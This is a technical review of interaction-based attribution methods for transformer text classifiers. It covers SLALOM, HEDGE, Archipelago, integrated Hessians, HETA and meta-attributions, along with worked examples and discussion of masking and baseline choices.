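Real transformers add a positional embedding, a vector that encodes a token's place in the text. Pérez and colleagues write that this "radically changes the picture". Leemann and colleagues accept that a network could then distinguish texts of different lengths, but argue that its feed-forward part would have to undo the softmax for every possible input. The number of inputs grows exponentially with length, far beyond what a layer of BERT's size could memorise.

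However, the network only has to undo a division, not memorise every input. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies this step for counting, where attention returns 1/c for a token that occurs c times. The paper shows that recovering c takes a feed-forward layer whose width grows linearly, not exponentially, with the maximum length. BERT's feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden units and its texts have at most 512 tokens, so the capacity argument does not rule out an additive BERT.

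*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a stronger result. Even with positional embeddings, replacing one token before the last position changes a transformer's final vector by at most a constant divided by the length of the text. A fixed transformer therefore can't give tokens constant weights at every length. But the constant in this bound can be large, and real texts have a maximum length.

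BERT also puts a special token at the start of every text, and the theorem treats this token as an ordinary one. Because it is always present, k copies of "perfect" no longer make up the whole input. If attention is uniform, the copies together get k/(k+1) of the weight, which is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for one, two and three copies. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses this fraction to represent counts, and *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a similar construction that reads the count from the weight left on the starting token.

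The most important gap for attribution is that the theorem is about one set of weights for all possible texts, while a surrogate usually has to fit only the masked versions of one text. If all the tokens of that text are different, no two subsets have the same proportions, and the proof's contradiction does not arise. If masking replaces tokens instead of deleting them, the length stays fixed, so uniform attention computes the sum of the tokens' values divided by a constant, which is additive. The theorem therefore does not imply Leemann and colleagues' conclusion that additive explanations of transformers cannot have high fidelity. Single-word scores reached an R² of 0.84 on the short film reviews discussed earlier.

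### Transformers trained on additive data

Leemann and colleagues answered the question empirically, using unmodified models with positional embeddings. They generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a fixed weight, and sampled each text's label using the sum of its words' weights as the log-odds. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions grew, regardless of the number of layers. Simple feed-forward networks followed the true linear relationship between repetitions and log-odds fairly well.

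The test is far from the training data, where texts of ten copies of "perfect" practically never occur. At a log-odds of 15 the label is almost always positive, so the model also gains very little by predicting 15 instead of 5. On ordinary texts from the same source, an additive surrogate predicted the transformers' outputs with a mean squared error of 0.20 to 0.51. The true log-odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the additive surrogate accounts for more than 90% of the variation. The softmax surrogate still had a lower error for all twelve models, between 0.07 and 0.28.

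The experiment shows that trained transformers tend not to add up repeated evidence, even when the data are additive. In related work, Yehudai and colleagues found that small transformers that had learned to count in texts of 50 tokens failed on longer ones.

### Two scores per token

The surrogate is called SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. Each token i has a value u(i) and an importance s(i). For a set S of kept tokens, the output is a weighted average of their values:

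v̂(S) = sum of p(i) · u(i) over all i in S

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / sum of exp(s(j)) over all j in S

When a token appears on its own, it gets a weight of 1, so the output is the token's value. When other tokens are present, its importance determines how much its value counts. Adding the same number to every token's importance doesn't change the output, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances, for instance at zero. This leaves 2n − 1 free parameters for n different tokens. A transformer with a single attention head can represent any such function exactly.

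They illustrate the difference with a four-layer BERT model. The additive surrogate in the table has a separate weight for each word in each position.

| Input | BERT | Additive | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

A second "perfect" adds nothing, so the additive surrogate has to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position, which makes its prediction for "worst perfect" badly wrong. SLALOM with equal importances averages the two values and is nearly right. But the additive surrogate fails only because it also has to fit the repetitions. If it had to explain only "worst perfect", it could use the weights −2.6 and 2.5, for a total of −0.1, which is also nearly right.

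Interactions arise because each token's weight depends on which others are present. Suppose two words have the values 1 and 3 and equal importances. Together they give 2, while their separate effects add up to 4, so the joint effect is −2. If the second word's importance is higher by 1.1, its weight rises to 3/4, the output is 2.5 and the joint effect is −1.5. In general, if i has the weight p in the pair, the joint effect is

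−(1 − p) · u(i) − p · u(j)

These calculations take the output for an empty text to be 0. SLALOM's formula does not define that output, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

A small number of parameters can therefore produce many interactions. If ten tokens all have the value 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is present. This is the OR function from earlier sections, which has 1,023 Möbius coefficients, but SLALOM can represent it with only 19 parameters.

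But an average always lies between the smallest and largest values. In the running example, "never" and "fails" each give −1 alone, so SLALOM must also give −1 for the two together, whatever their importances. The model returns 1, so SLALOM cannot represent this kind of negation. An additive surrogate with a constant of −3 and a weight of 2 for each word fits all three outputs, also with three parameters. SLALOM also ignores word order and gives every occurrence of a word the same two scores. Leemann and colleagues note that it does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses, and advise against using it for linear models.

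### Recovering the scores from one- and two-token inputs

If a model is exactly a SLALOM and not constant, 2|V| − 1 forward passes determine all its scores, where |V| is the number of different tokens. First, run the model on each token alone. The |V| outputs are the values. Then run it on pairs to get the importances. For tokens i and j with different values, the weight of i in the pair is

p = (v(both) − u(j)) / (u(i) − u(j))

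and the difference in importance is

s(i) − s(j) = log(p / (1 − p))

(This logarithm appears with the opposite sign in the paper's proof.) Comparing every other token with one reference token takes |V| − 1 passes. Tokens that have the same value as the reference need a second reference with a different value. The fixed sum of the importances then determines the importances' absolute level. For 100 different tokens, this takes 199 passes, whereas a regression on all pairs has 5,051 coefficients.

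In the BERT example, the weight of "perfect" is (0.0 + 2.6)/(2.5 + 2.6) = 0.51, so its importance exceeds that of "worst" by only 0.04.

The procedure is unstable when the two values are close, because it divides by their difference. Suppose the values are 1.0 and 0.9 and the importances are equal, so the pair's true output is 0.95. If the model returns 0.98, the formula gives a weight of 0.8 and an importance difference of 1.39, as if one token counted four times as much as the other. If it returns 1.01, the weight is 1.1 and the logarithm is undefined. With values of 2.5 and −2.5, an error of 0.03 would change the importance difference by only 0.02. Such errors are unavoidable because no real transformer is exactly a SLALOM, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to larger samples instead.

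### Two fitting procedures without a guarantee

The faster procedure, SLALOM-eff, runs the model on 5,000 random two-token sequences made from the words of the text. It starts with all scores at zero and lowers the mean squared error by stochastic gradient descent, computing each step from a small random batch of the sequences. Each pass takes little compute because the input is short, but the model's outputs on two-token sequences are weak evidence of how it treats a word within a full review.

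SLALOM-fidel stays closer to the original. It removes up to five random tokens from the text, records the outputs, and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the importances fixed and fit the values. The output is linear in the values, so this is ordinary least squares.
2. Keep the values fixed and fit the importances. Multiplying the equation for each output by its softmax denominator makes it linear in exp(s(i)), so this step is also a least-squares problem, with constraints that exclude negative and all-zero solutions.

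The multiplication in the second step changes the loss by weighting each error in proportion to the denominator, so this step can increase the squared error that the first step minimises. The usual argument that alternating steps never raise the loss therefore does not apply.

The joint problem is also not convex, as the "never fails" example shows. Fitting SLALOM to the three outputs −1, −1 and 1 with equal importances gives a value of −1/3 for both words and a total squared error of 2.67. Making either word dominate lowers the error towards 2. There are thus two equally good directions with a worse point between them, which is impossible for a convex loss. The error never reaches 2 for any finite importances, so no best solution exists. Full-batch gradient descent from zero would stop at the worse point because the gradients for the two words are identical, although the randomness of small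 batches would probably break the tie.

The recovery theorem guarantees that only one set of scores fits a true SLALOM perfectly. Either procedure may still fail to find those scores, and the theorem does not cover models of another form. The evidence for convergence is experimental. Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on data generated by a known SLALOM, then fitted a new SLALOM to the transformers' outputs. The mean squared error was below 0.0002 for the outputs and below 0.02 for the scores.

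### Results on film and restaurant reviews

The main tests used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with two layers for IMDB film reviews and six for Yelp restaurant reviews. To test fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and compared the actual change in output with the change each method predicted. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network's layers.

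It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the softmax. When SLALOM removes a set of tokens, its output changes by

−[sum of p(i) · (u(i) − v̂(all))] / (1 − sum of p(i))

where both sums run over the removed tokens and p(i) is their weight in the full text. The numerator is additive, so the tokens interact only through the denominator. If ten tokens are missing from a 200-token review and all weights are equal, the denominator is 0.95, and the prediction differs from an additive one by about 5%. This is too little to explain a 70% reduction, so either a few tokens have most of the weight or the training inputs matter more. SLALOM-fidel learns from texts with a few tokens removed, just like those in the test. An additive least-squares fit to the same texts would separate the two explanations.

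SLALOM-eff is the faster variant. With 5,000 samples, it took 2.0 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.8 for SLALOM-fidel, 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP (the KernelSHAP regression). LRP took 0.02 seconds, but it needs access to the network's internals and separate code for each architecture.

The deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction drops. It needs one score per token, and Leemann and colleagues use exp(s(i)) · u(i). They derive this score from the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, but that effect is proportional to exp(s(i)) · (u(i) − v̂(all)), so the two agree only if the full output, v̂(all), is zero. Suppose one token has a value of 1 and a weight of 3/4, and another has a value of 2 and a weight of 1/4. The published score ranks the first token higher, yet removing it raises the output from 1.25 to 2.

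| Deletion score (higher is better) | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 |

SHAP does as well as SLALOM on IMDB and better on Yelp. The test uses only the ranking of the tokens, so an additive method can do well even if it predicts the outputs poorly.

Having two scores helps find words that affect a model's prediction too strongly. In a case study on a BERT model for film reviews, Leemann and colleagues looked for words with high importance and strongly negative values, and found "somehow", "anyway", "without" and "never", among others. They then changed a review's classification from positive to negative with four small edits, some of which added such words, while leaving the review's content essentially unchanged.

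*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later introduced AT2, a method that approximates the effect of removing parts of the input with an additive surrogate and computes the surrogate's weights from the model's own attention. AT2 learns how to use the attention weights from a set of examples, and can then score new inputs with little compute. Its surrogate has no interaction terms, so unlike SLALOM it uses attention to save forward passes rather than to represent how tokens act together.

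## Building groups step by step and using the model's gradients

A researcher can also find or score groups of tokens without fitting a surrogate. Some methods search for groups by testing where a sentence divides cleanly or which pairs of tokens interact. Others use derivatives of the model's output, which requires access to the network's internals.

### Splitting a sentence at its weakest interaction

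HEDGE works from the top down. Chen, Zheng and Ji introduced it in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the whole sentence as one segment.
2. For every possible cut in every segment, estimate the Shapley interaction index of the two parts, treating each part and each remaining segment as a single player.
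3. Make the cut where the interaction is weakest.
4. Repeat until every segment is a single word.

Each segment also gets its own score, which is the model's margin in favour of the predicted class when the input keeps only that segment. In the resulting tree, "never fails" ideally stays together until a late split and has a positive score, while the separate words "never" and "fails" below it have negative scores.

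A sentence of n words has n(n−1)/2 candidate cuts over all steps, or 190 for 20 words. HEDGE uses only nearby segments as context to save forward passes. With two such segments, each cut requires at most 16 masked inputs, so a 20-word sentence requires at most 3,040.

The search can miss interactions because it never rejoins what it has cut. It also considers only unbroken stretches of text, so it cannot group "neither" with "nor" without including the words between them. It can even separate neighbouring words that interact. If the first word of a three-word segment has a joint effect of +2 with the second word and −2 with the third, its joint effect with the two together is zero, and HEDGE would cut after the first word even though it interacts with both of the others.

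Chen, Zheng and Ji tested HEDGE on film-review classifiers built with BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which is an older, recurrent type of network. They deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how much the prediction dropped. They also scattered the words of important phrases across the sentence to see whether the model relied on each phrase as a unit. This second test is hard to interpret because scattering any phrase also damages the grammar.

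### Detecting pairs and merging them

Archipelago, from *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), starts with pairs of tokens. It computes each pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all other tokens masked and once with all of them present, and ranks the pairs by the average of the two squared derivatives. Pairs above a cutoff count as interacting, and the algorithm merges any that share a token. A merged group's score is the model's output with only that group present, minus its output for the fully masked text.

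For n tokens, this takes n² + n + 2 forward passes, which is 422 for 20 tokens and 10,102 for 100. Archipelago's squaring step lets it detect the pairs in the earlier majority-vote example, where the Shapley interaction index is zero.

Testing two contexts can still miss interactions. For example, if two tokens interact only when exactly one of two other tokens is present, both derivatives are zero. Merging can also make groups too large. If "a" interacts with "b" and "b" with "c", the algorithm groups all three even if they have no joint effect beyond their pairs. A long chain of such pairs can put most of a sentence into one group.

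The final score also measures a group's total effect rather than the interaction within it. In the two-word example, the interaction between "never" and "fails" is 3, but the merged group scores 1 − 0 = 1. A total score is suitable for comparison with human judgments, and Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu compared their scores for BERT with the sentiment people had assigned to whole phrases.

These experiments used models that are now small and old. For texts of several hundred tokens, SPEX and ProxySPEX can also attribute predictions to interactions among groups of tokens, without testing every pair or requiring the tokens to be neighbours.

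### Scoring the phrases of a parse tree

If a parser supplies the groups, no search is necessary. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score the phrases of a sentence's parse tree this way. Their method builds on integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Integrated gradients moves the input x in a straight line from a baseline b, such as a neutral vector for every token, and averages the derivatives along the way:

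IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i over the points b + t(x − b), for t from 0 to 1

Here i is one coordinate of a token's vector, and the scores of all coordinates add up to f(x) − f(b). The phrase method then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at m + 1 evenly spaced points on the line.
2. For each phrase, word, token and coordinate in the tree, average the derivative in the direction of that group's own change from baseline to input.
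3. Take absolute values and divide them by their total. The results are called dividends.
4. Give each phrase the sum of the dividends of all groups inside it, including its own.

Only the first step runs the model, with one forward and one backward pass per point, so scoring more phrases adds little computation. But the method can only score groups that the parser produces.

A more serious problem is what the dividends measure. A directional derivative is a weighted sum of ordinary derivatives, so step 2 gives

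(sum of IG(i) over i in the group) / (length of the group's change from b to x)

This contains no term for a joint effect. Suppose each word has one coordinate that runs from 0 (masked) to 1 (present), and the output is −a − b + 3ab, where a stands for "never" and b for "fails". This function matches the example's four values. Each word's integrated gradient is 0.5, and the dividends are 0.29 for each word and 0.41 for the pair. The additive function 0.5a + 0.5b gives the same dividends, although its words do not interact.

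In a worked example from Sikdar and colleagues, an XLNet model rates "Frenetic but not really funny." as negative. The phrase "not really funny" has a value of 0.454, while "not", "really" and "funny" have values of 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453. "Frenetic but" also exceeds the sum of its two words by only 0.001. The thousands of single coordinates take up nearly all of the total, and the negation adds almost nothing. Sikdar and colleagues conclude from tests on three sentiment datasets that the method captures negation, but the phrase values in this example do not support that conclusion.

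### Integrated Hessians

Detecting an interaction with derivatives requires a second derivative, which measures how one token's effect changes as another token changes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own output. For two different coordinates i and j, this gives the integrated Hessian

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) · ∫∫ s·t · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j ds dt

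with s and t running from 0 to 1 and the second derivative taken at b + st(x − b). The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives. To get a score for two tokens, add up Γ over all their coordinates. There are also diagonal scores Γ(i, i), and all the scores together add up to f(x) − f(b).

The integrand of the double integral depends only on the product u = st, so the double integral equals a single integral along the line with weight u · ln(1/u), which takes less computation. In the example, the second derivative is 3 everywhere and the weight integrates to 1/4, so Γ is 0.75 in each direction.

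Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee applied the method to a DistilBERT model trained to rate film reviews. They found negative interactions between negative adjectives in the same sentence, as one would expect if the first adjective already makes the review negative.

### Integration steps and kinks

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points, and the scores add up to the output only if there are enough points. For the function x₁ · x₂², with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the rule of Sikdar and colleagues gives integrated gradients that add up to 1.05 with m = 10 and 1.01 with m = 50, when the true total is 1. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b) is therefore an easy way to check whether there are enough points, although errors of opposite sign can cancel.

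Approximating sharp changes takes many more points. The ReLU activation returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. A network that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) implements an AND of two tokens, which is a pure interaction, but a sum over points gives an interaction of zero between them because practically no point falls exactly on the kink.

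After training, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve with adjustable sharpness. At a sharpness of 100, the correct integrated Hessian for the AND is about 0.173 in each direction. Ten points, one in the middle of each tenth of the line, still give 0.000, while a hundred give 0.173. A softer curve needs fewer points, but the explanation is then of a slightly different model. Many transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, use the smooth GELU activation, so they do not need this replacement. These models can still change sharply along the line, so the number of points needs checking for each one.

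### Why second derivatives take so much memory

The Hessian of a language model has one row and one column for each coordinate of each token. GPT-J uses 4,096 coordinates per token, so a text of 512 tokens has about 2.1 million coordinates. The matrix would have 4.4 trillion entries and take 17.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector without forming the matrix, so the full Hessian never has to be stored. If the vector is one token's change from baseline to input, a single product gives that token's interactions with all the others at one point on the line. Computing all pairs among 100 tokens at 50 points then takes 5,000 products. Each product takes more computation and memory than an ordinary gradient, because the software has to differentiate the backward pass and keep its intermediate results in memory along with those of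 the forward pass.

### HETA scores single tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use these products for models that generate text. The score of token i for the next token is

M(i) · (β · S(i) + γ · K(i))

M(i) is the share of the attention flow that reaches the predicted position from token i, weighted by the size of the token's value vectors. S(i) measures curvature, using Hessian-vector products with random vectors. K(i) measures how much masking token i changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The weights β and γ are both 0.5.

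HETA uses the Hessian but does not measure interactions between tokens. Its main formula and algorithm use only the block of the Hessian for token i, which describes how the output curves when that token alone changes. In the function −a − b + 3ab, this curvature is zero for both words, and the interaction is entirely in the part of the Hessian that HETA leaves out. An appendix defines S(i) with whole rows, which would include the other tokens, but it sums absolute values, so it would not show which tokens interact.

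The main test uses 2,000 texts, each made of a story passage followed by a science passage that answers a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens that support the answer. One metric is defined as the share of the attribution on marked tokens minus the share on the story, so it cannot exceed 1. The reported values on GPT-J are 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for the next-best method, so the computation must differ from the definition. Another test on the same texts measures overlap with the marked tokens using an F1 score, from 0 to 1. Averaged over four models, HETA scores 0.81 and the best competing method scores 0.63. HETA's score falls to 0.72 without the Hessian term and to 0.64 without the attention term, so the second derivatives help, but less than the attention flow does.

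The reported running time is also hard to accept, because the published algorithm cannot have run that fast on the stated hardware. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds and 53.2 gigabytes for 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens on GPT-J, using one A100 processor. Computing K(i) alone requires a masked pass for every token, or about a million passes. Even at the processor's theoretical peak speed, these would take about 11 hours, or more than five if the code reused its computations for the unchanged start of each text.

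### Pairs across two texts

Pair scores for a Siamese encoder require only first derivatives. This kind of model uses the same network to turn two texts into two vectors, then compares them, for instance by their dot product. Search engines use such models to match questions with documents. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) integrate the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the output vector, along a line for each text. This divides each text's vector into one contribution per token. The score of a pair of tokens, one from each text, is the dot product of their contributions.

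The scores add up to

s(x, y) − s(x, r) − s(r, y) + s(r, r)

where s is the similarity, x and y are the texts, and r is the reference text that serves as the baseline. This is the discrete derivative from earlier sections with whole texts in place of tokens. The method works because a dot product is linear in each vector, so all interaction between the texts occurs in the final step. For the same reason, it gives no scores for interactions within a text. "Never fails" in a document affects the contributions of both words, but the pair gets no score of its own.

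The method requires one backward pass per output coordinate at each point, so using 50 points with an encoder that has 768 output coordinates takes 38,400 backward passes per text. In a pilot study, Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó found that a few token pairs, mostly nouns and verbs, often explained much of the similarity.

### Carrying a group's contribution through the layers

Contextual decomposition scores a chosen group of tokens by splitting every internal vector into a part that comes from the group and a remainder. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced it for LSTMs in 2018, and later work extended it to BERT and other transformers. At the input, the group's tokens belong entirely to the first part and all other tokens to the second. Linear steps transform the two parts separately. After the last layer, the first part's share of the logit is the group's score. Scoring a group takes one modified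 forward pass, with no masking or gradients.

Nonlinear steps cause the difficulty because there is no unique way to divide their output between the group and the remainder. Suppose a network computes the two-word example as −a − b + 3 · ReLU(a + b − 1), and the chosen group is "never". One rule credits the group with the ReLU's output when the remainder is zero. That output is 0, so "never" scores −1. Another rule, as in a Shapley value, averages that output with the drop in the ReLU's output when the group is removed and the remainder is present. The drop is 1, so the average is 0.5 and "never" scores −1 + 3 · 0.5 = 0.5.

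The scores for "fails" are the same by symmetry, and the pair scores 1 under both rules. Subtracting the single scores from the pair's score gives an interaction of 3 under the first rule and 0 under the second, because the second rule has already divided the joint effect between the words. Attention requires more such choices, because it multiplies queries by keys and the products mix the two parts. A contextual decomposition score therefore depends on the division rules as much as on the group.

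*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu et al., 2024) applies the method with an internal component, such as an attention head, as the source instead of a group of tokens. On three standard tasks, the components it identified were compared with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. The average area under the ROC curve was 97%, where 50% corresponds to random guessing and 100% to perfect agreement.

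### Applying an attribution method to its own output

Integrated Hessians come from applying integrated gradients twice, and other attribution methods can be applied twice in the same way. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) show that simply applying a method twice mixes individual effects with joint ones. To correct this, they keep a target token i present, mask subsets of the other tokens, and record i's attribution each time. These attributions define the value function of a new game. The Shapley value of token j in this game is the meta-attribution j → i, the influence of j on i's attribution. The attribution of i with all other tokens masked is its individual effect.

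In the two-word example, "never" has a Shapley value of −1 when "fails" is masked and 0.5 when "fails" is present. The individual effect of "never" is therefore −1, and the influence of "fails" on it is 1.5.

| Method | "Never" alone | "Fails" alone | "Fails" → "never" | "Never" → "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value applied twice | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
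| Meta-attribution of the Shapley value | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to 1, the output for both words, but only the last row recovers each word's separate effect of −1 and their joint effect of 3. The other methods also vary the target token, which moves half of the joint effect into the individual scores.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that, with the Shapley value as the starting method, the two directions add up to the Shapley-Taylor score for pairs (ℓ = 2). A group R contributes I(R)/|R| to the Shapley value of each member. If i stays present, the other |R| − 1 members share this amount equally, so j → i receives I(R)/(|R| · (|R| − 1)). Adding the other direction doubles this to I(R)/C(|R|, 2), the Shapley-Taylor formula given earlier. With integrated gradients as the starting method, the sum is the Sum of Powers score from *Distributing Synergy Functions*.

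The first of these results adds no direction, because the Shapley version is always symmetric. Only methods that use the model's internals give a direction. For x₁ · x₂² with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients gives 1/3 for x₂ → x₁ and 2/3 for x₁ → x₂. For x₁² · x₂ the two values are swapped, although both functions have the same output on all four masked inputs. A directed score therefore depends on how the network responds to inputs partway between masked and present, or on its internal steps. It describes how one token changes another's attribution, but does not show that information flows from the first to the second.

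For language models, Baniecki and colleagues start from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. In a prompt about a chest scan, the presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the attribution of "embolism", a difference that a symmetric score would hide. The method uses 32 · (n − 1) masked prompts for a prompt of n tokens, or 928 for 30 tokens.

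Baniecki and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 models on 21 prompts in which people had marked two to four interacting pairs, such as "not bad". Meta-attributions found these pairs more often than plain AttnLRP did. However, the baseline was weak because it scored each pair by adding the two tokens' signed attributions, which lowers the score of pairs whose attributions have opposite signs. They describe the language test as a qualitative showcase.

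Their experiment on image-text models is larger. Each test image is a grid of four photographs, and the caption names up to four of the objects. The score is the share of the interaction between words and image patches that falls on the correct pairs, and random interaction values get 0.25. The table gives results for captions with four objects. Its last row shows a later version of the Siamese-encoder method, adapted to images and captions.

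| Method | CLIP | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 (larger patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based attribution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Its meta-attribution | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Siamese-encoder attribution | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The first row is at chance by design, since one score per patch cannot show which word the patch belongs to. The Siamese method in the last row is a more informative comparison. It does about as well on the first two models but much worse on SigLIP-2, and Baniecki and colleagues report that it takes much longer to compute.

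## How masking and test metrics affect the result, and what each method costs

All the methods so far, including the gradient methods with their baselines, compare a text with versions of it that lack some tokens, so the scores reflect what the model does with those versions. If the model handles masked text very differently from real text, a surrogate can reproduce the masked outputs perfectly and still poorly represent how the model processes the original.

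### Masks the model never learned to read

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a simple example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate single words and then explains a rating by masking the word. The explanation uses the model's output for a lone [MASK], which never appeared in the training data, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings. The same problem affects v(none), the output for the fully masked text, in many other models.

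Hase and colleagues reject the common complaint that one can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. They argue that for one fixed model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the change. They object instead that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, not its random initialization.

Masking more tokens makes an input less natural. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that the vectors BERT and RoBERTa compute for a whole text moved further from those of real texts as more tokens were masked, though masking a couple of tokens in a long text had little effect. This matters when choosing an index, because indices depend on texts with different amounts of masking. The Möbius coefficient of a pair uses only texts with at most two tokens left, which are among the least natural inputs. Fourier coefficients and Faith-Banzhaf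 scores depend mostly on texts with about half their tokens.

Masking can also push predictions toward particular classes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this by comparing how often a model picks each class on original and masked inputs, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies match. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". Even after fine-tuning on masked questions, the divergence was 0.17 on one dataset and 0.15 on another. Fine-tuning an image model for brain scans on masked inputs reduced its divergence to 0.0007.

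Such a bias can create interactions that have nothing to do with the text. Suppose each word in a 20-word text has a purely additive effect, but masking m words also lowers the output by 0.01 · m². Every pair of words then has a joint effect of −0.02, whichever other words are masked. These effects are small, but they add up to −3.8 across the 190 pairs.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. They multiply the logit vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, choosing both so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. A single correction may do little for interactions, however. If v is a single log-odds value, the correction turns it into a · v + b, which multiplies every interaction by a and leaves their ranking unchanged.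 Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of masked tokens, which could remove the artificial pairs in the 20-word example. But because the correction is trained to restore the original prediction, it may also hide some real effects of removing evidence.

### [MASK], [UNK], deletion or a learned baseline

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove the same randomly chosen tokens, using ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and treated a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a less natural input. The best two methods were replacing tokens with [MASK] and blocking attention to them. On film reviews, replacing a token's vector with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did. Deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention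 did.

The fifth method averages predictions over replacement words from a language model, and it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is a questionable measure here because a language model might fill the gap in "The film was [MASK]" with "terrible", which makes a natural sentence but reverses a positive review. The classifier would then be right to change its prediction.

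The comparison did not include [UNK], which *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends. The paper argues against deletion because it shifts the positions of the remaining tokens, which disturbs the attention between them. It also advises against [MASK] because BERT learned to fill such gaps with suitable words, so the model may partly restore what the mask removed and make the missing word look less important.

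Qin and colleagues defend [MASK] as standard for text, arguing that it removes a word's meaning without creating the artificial signals that grey patches can create in images. This is plausible for BERT, which was trained with [MASK] throughout, but Qin and colleagues study models that generate text from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have no trained baseline of this kind. The paper uses [MASK] for its own model, which learned to treat it as missing information. Kang and colleagues used [UNK] with a Llama 3 model. The Llama 3 tokenizer has no symbol for unknown words, so the model presumably treated the "[UNK]" in place of each missing word or sentence as ordinary text in brackets.

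Masks aren't neutral even for models trained with them. Diffusion language models generate text by gradually replacing masks with words. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 extra masks to their inputs and found that the gradients of the answer were markedly larger with respect to these masks than to real words. The evidence is mixed, because one family of models had large gradients but performed just as well.

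Another way to judge a baseline is to check whether the model's output for it is close to zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested inputs made only of [MASK] and inputs made only of the padding token. At a length of 100 tokens, the outputs were 0.07 for [MASK] and 1.12 for padding. For a single token, they were nearly equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. Switching masks in the 100-token case would therefore change v(none) by 1.05, and with it the total of all scores under an efficient index, even with the same model and text.

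Some researchers learn the baseline instead. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use what they call causal patterns to check whether a baseline value removes a variable's information, and propose a way to learn the best value. A bad baseline can split one interaction into several. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1, a baseline of 0 gives a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, which is 1 for the pair. A baseline of 0.5 gives four coefficients of 0.25, for the constant, each single input and the pair. But if a researcher selects a baseline because it gives few interactions, the result is no longer independent evidence that the model is sparse.

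Some evidence suggests that the choice of replacement matters less for broad conclusions. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) repeated a hate-speech detection experiment, replacing words with [MASK] instead of with words from a language model. The scores changed, but the overall trends remained and still supported the paper's hypotheses. Using [MASK] was also faster. However, a trend over many texts can hold even when the explanations of individual texts change.

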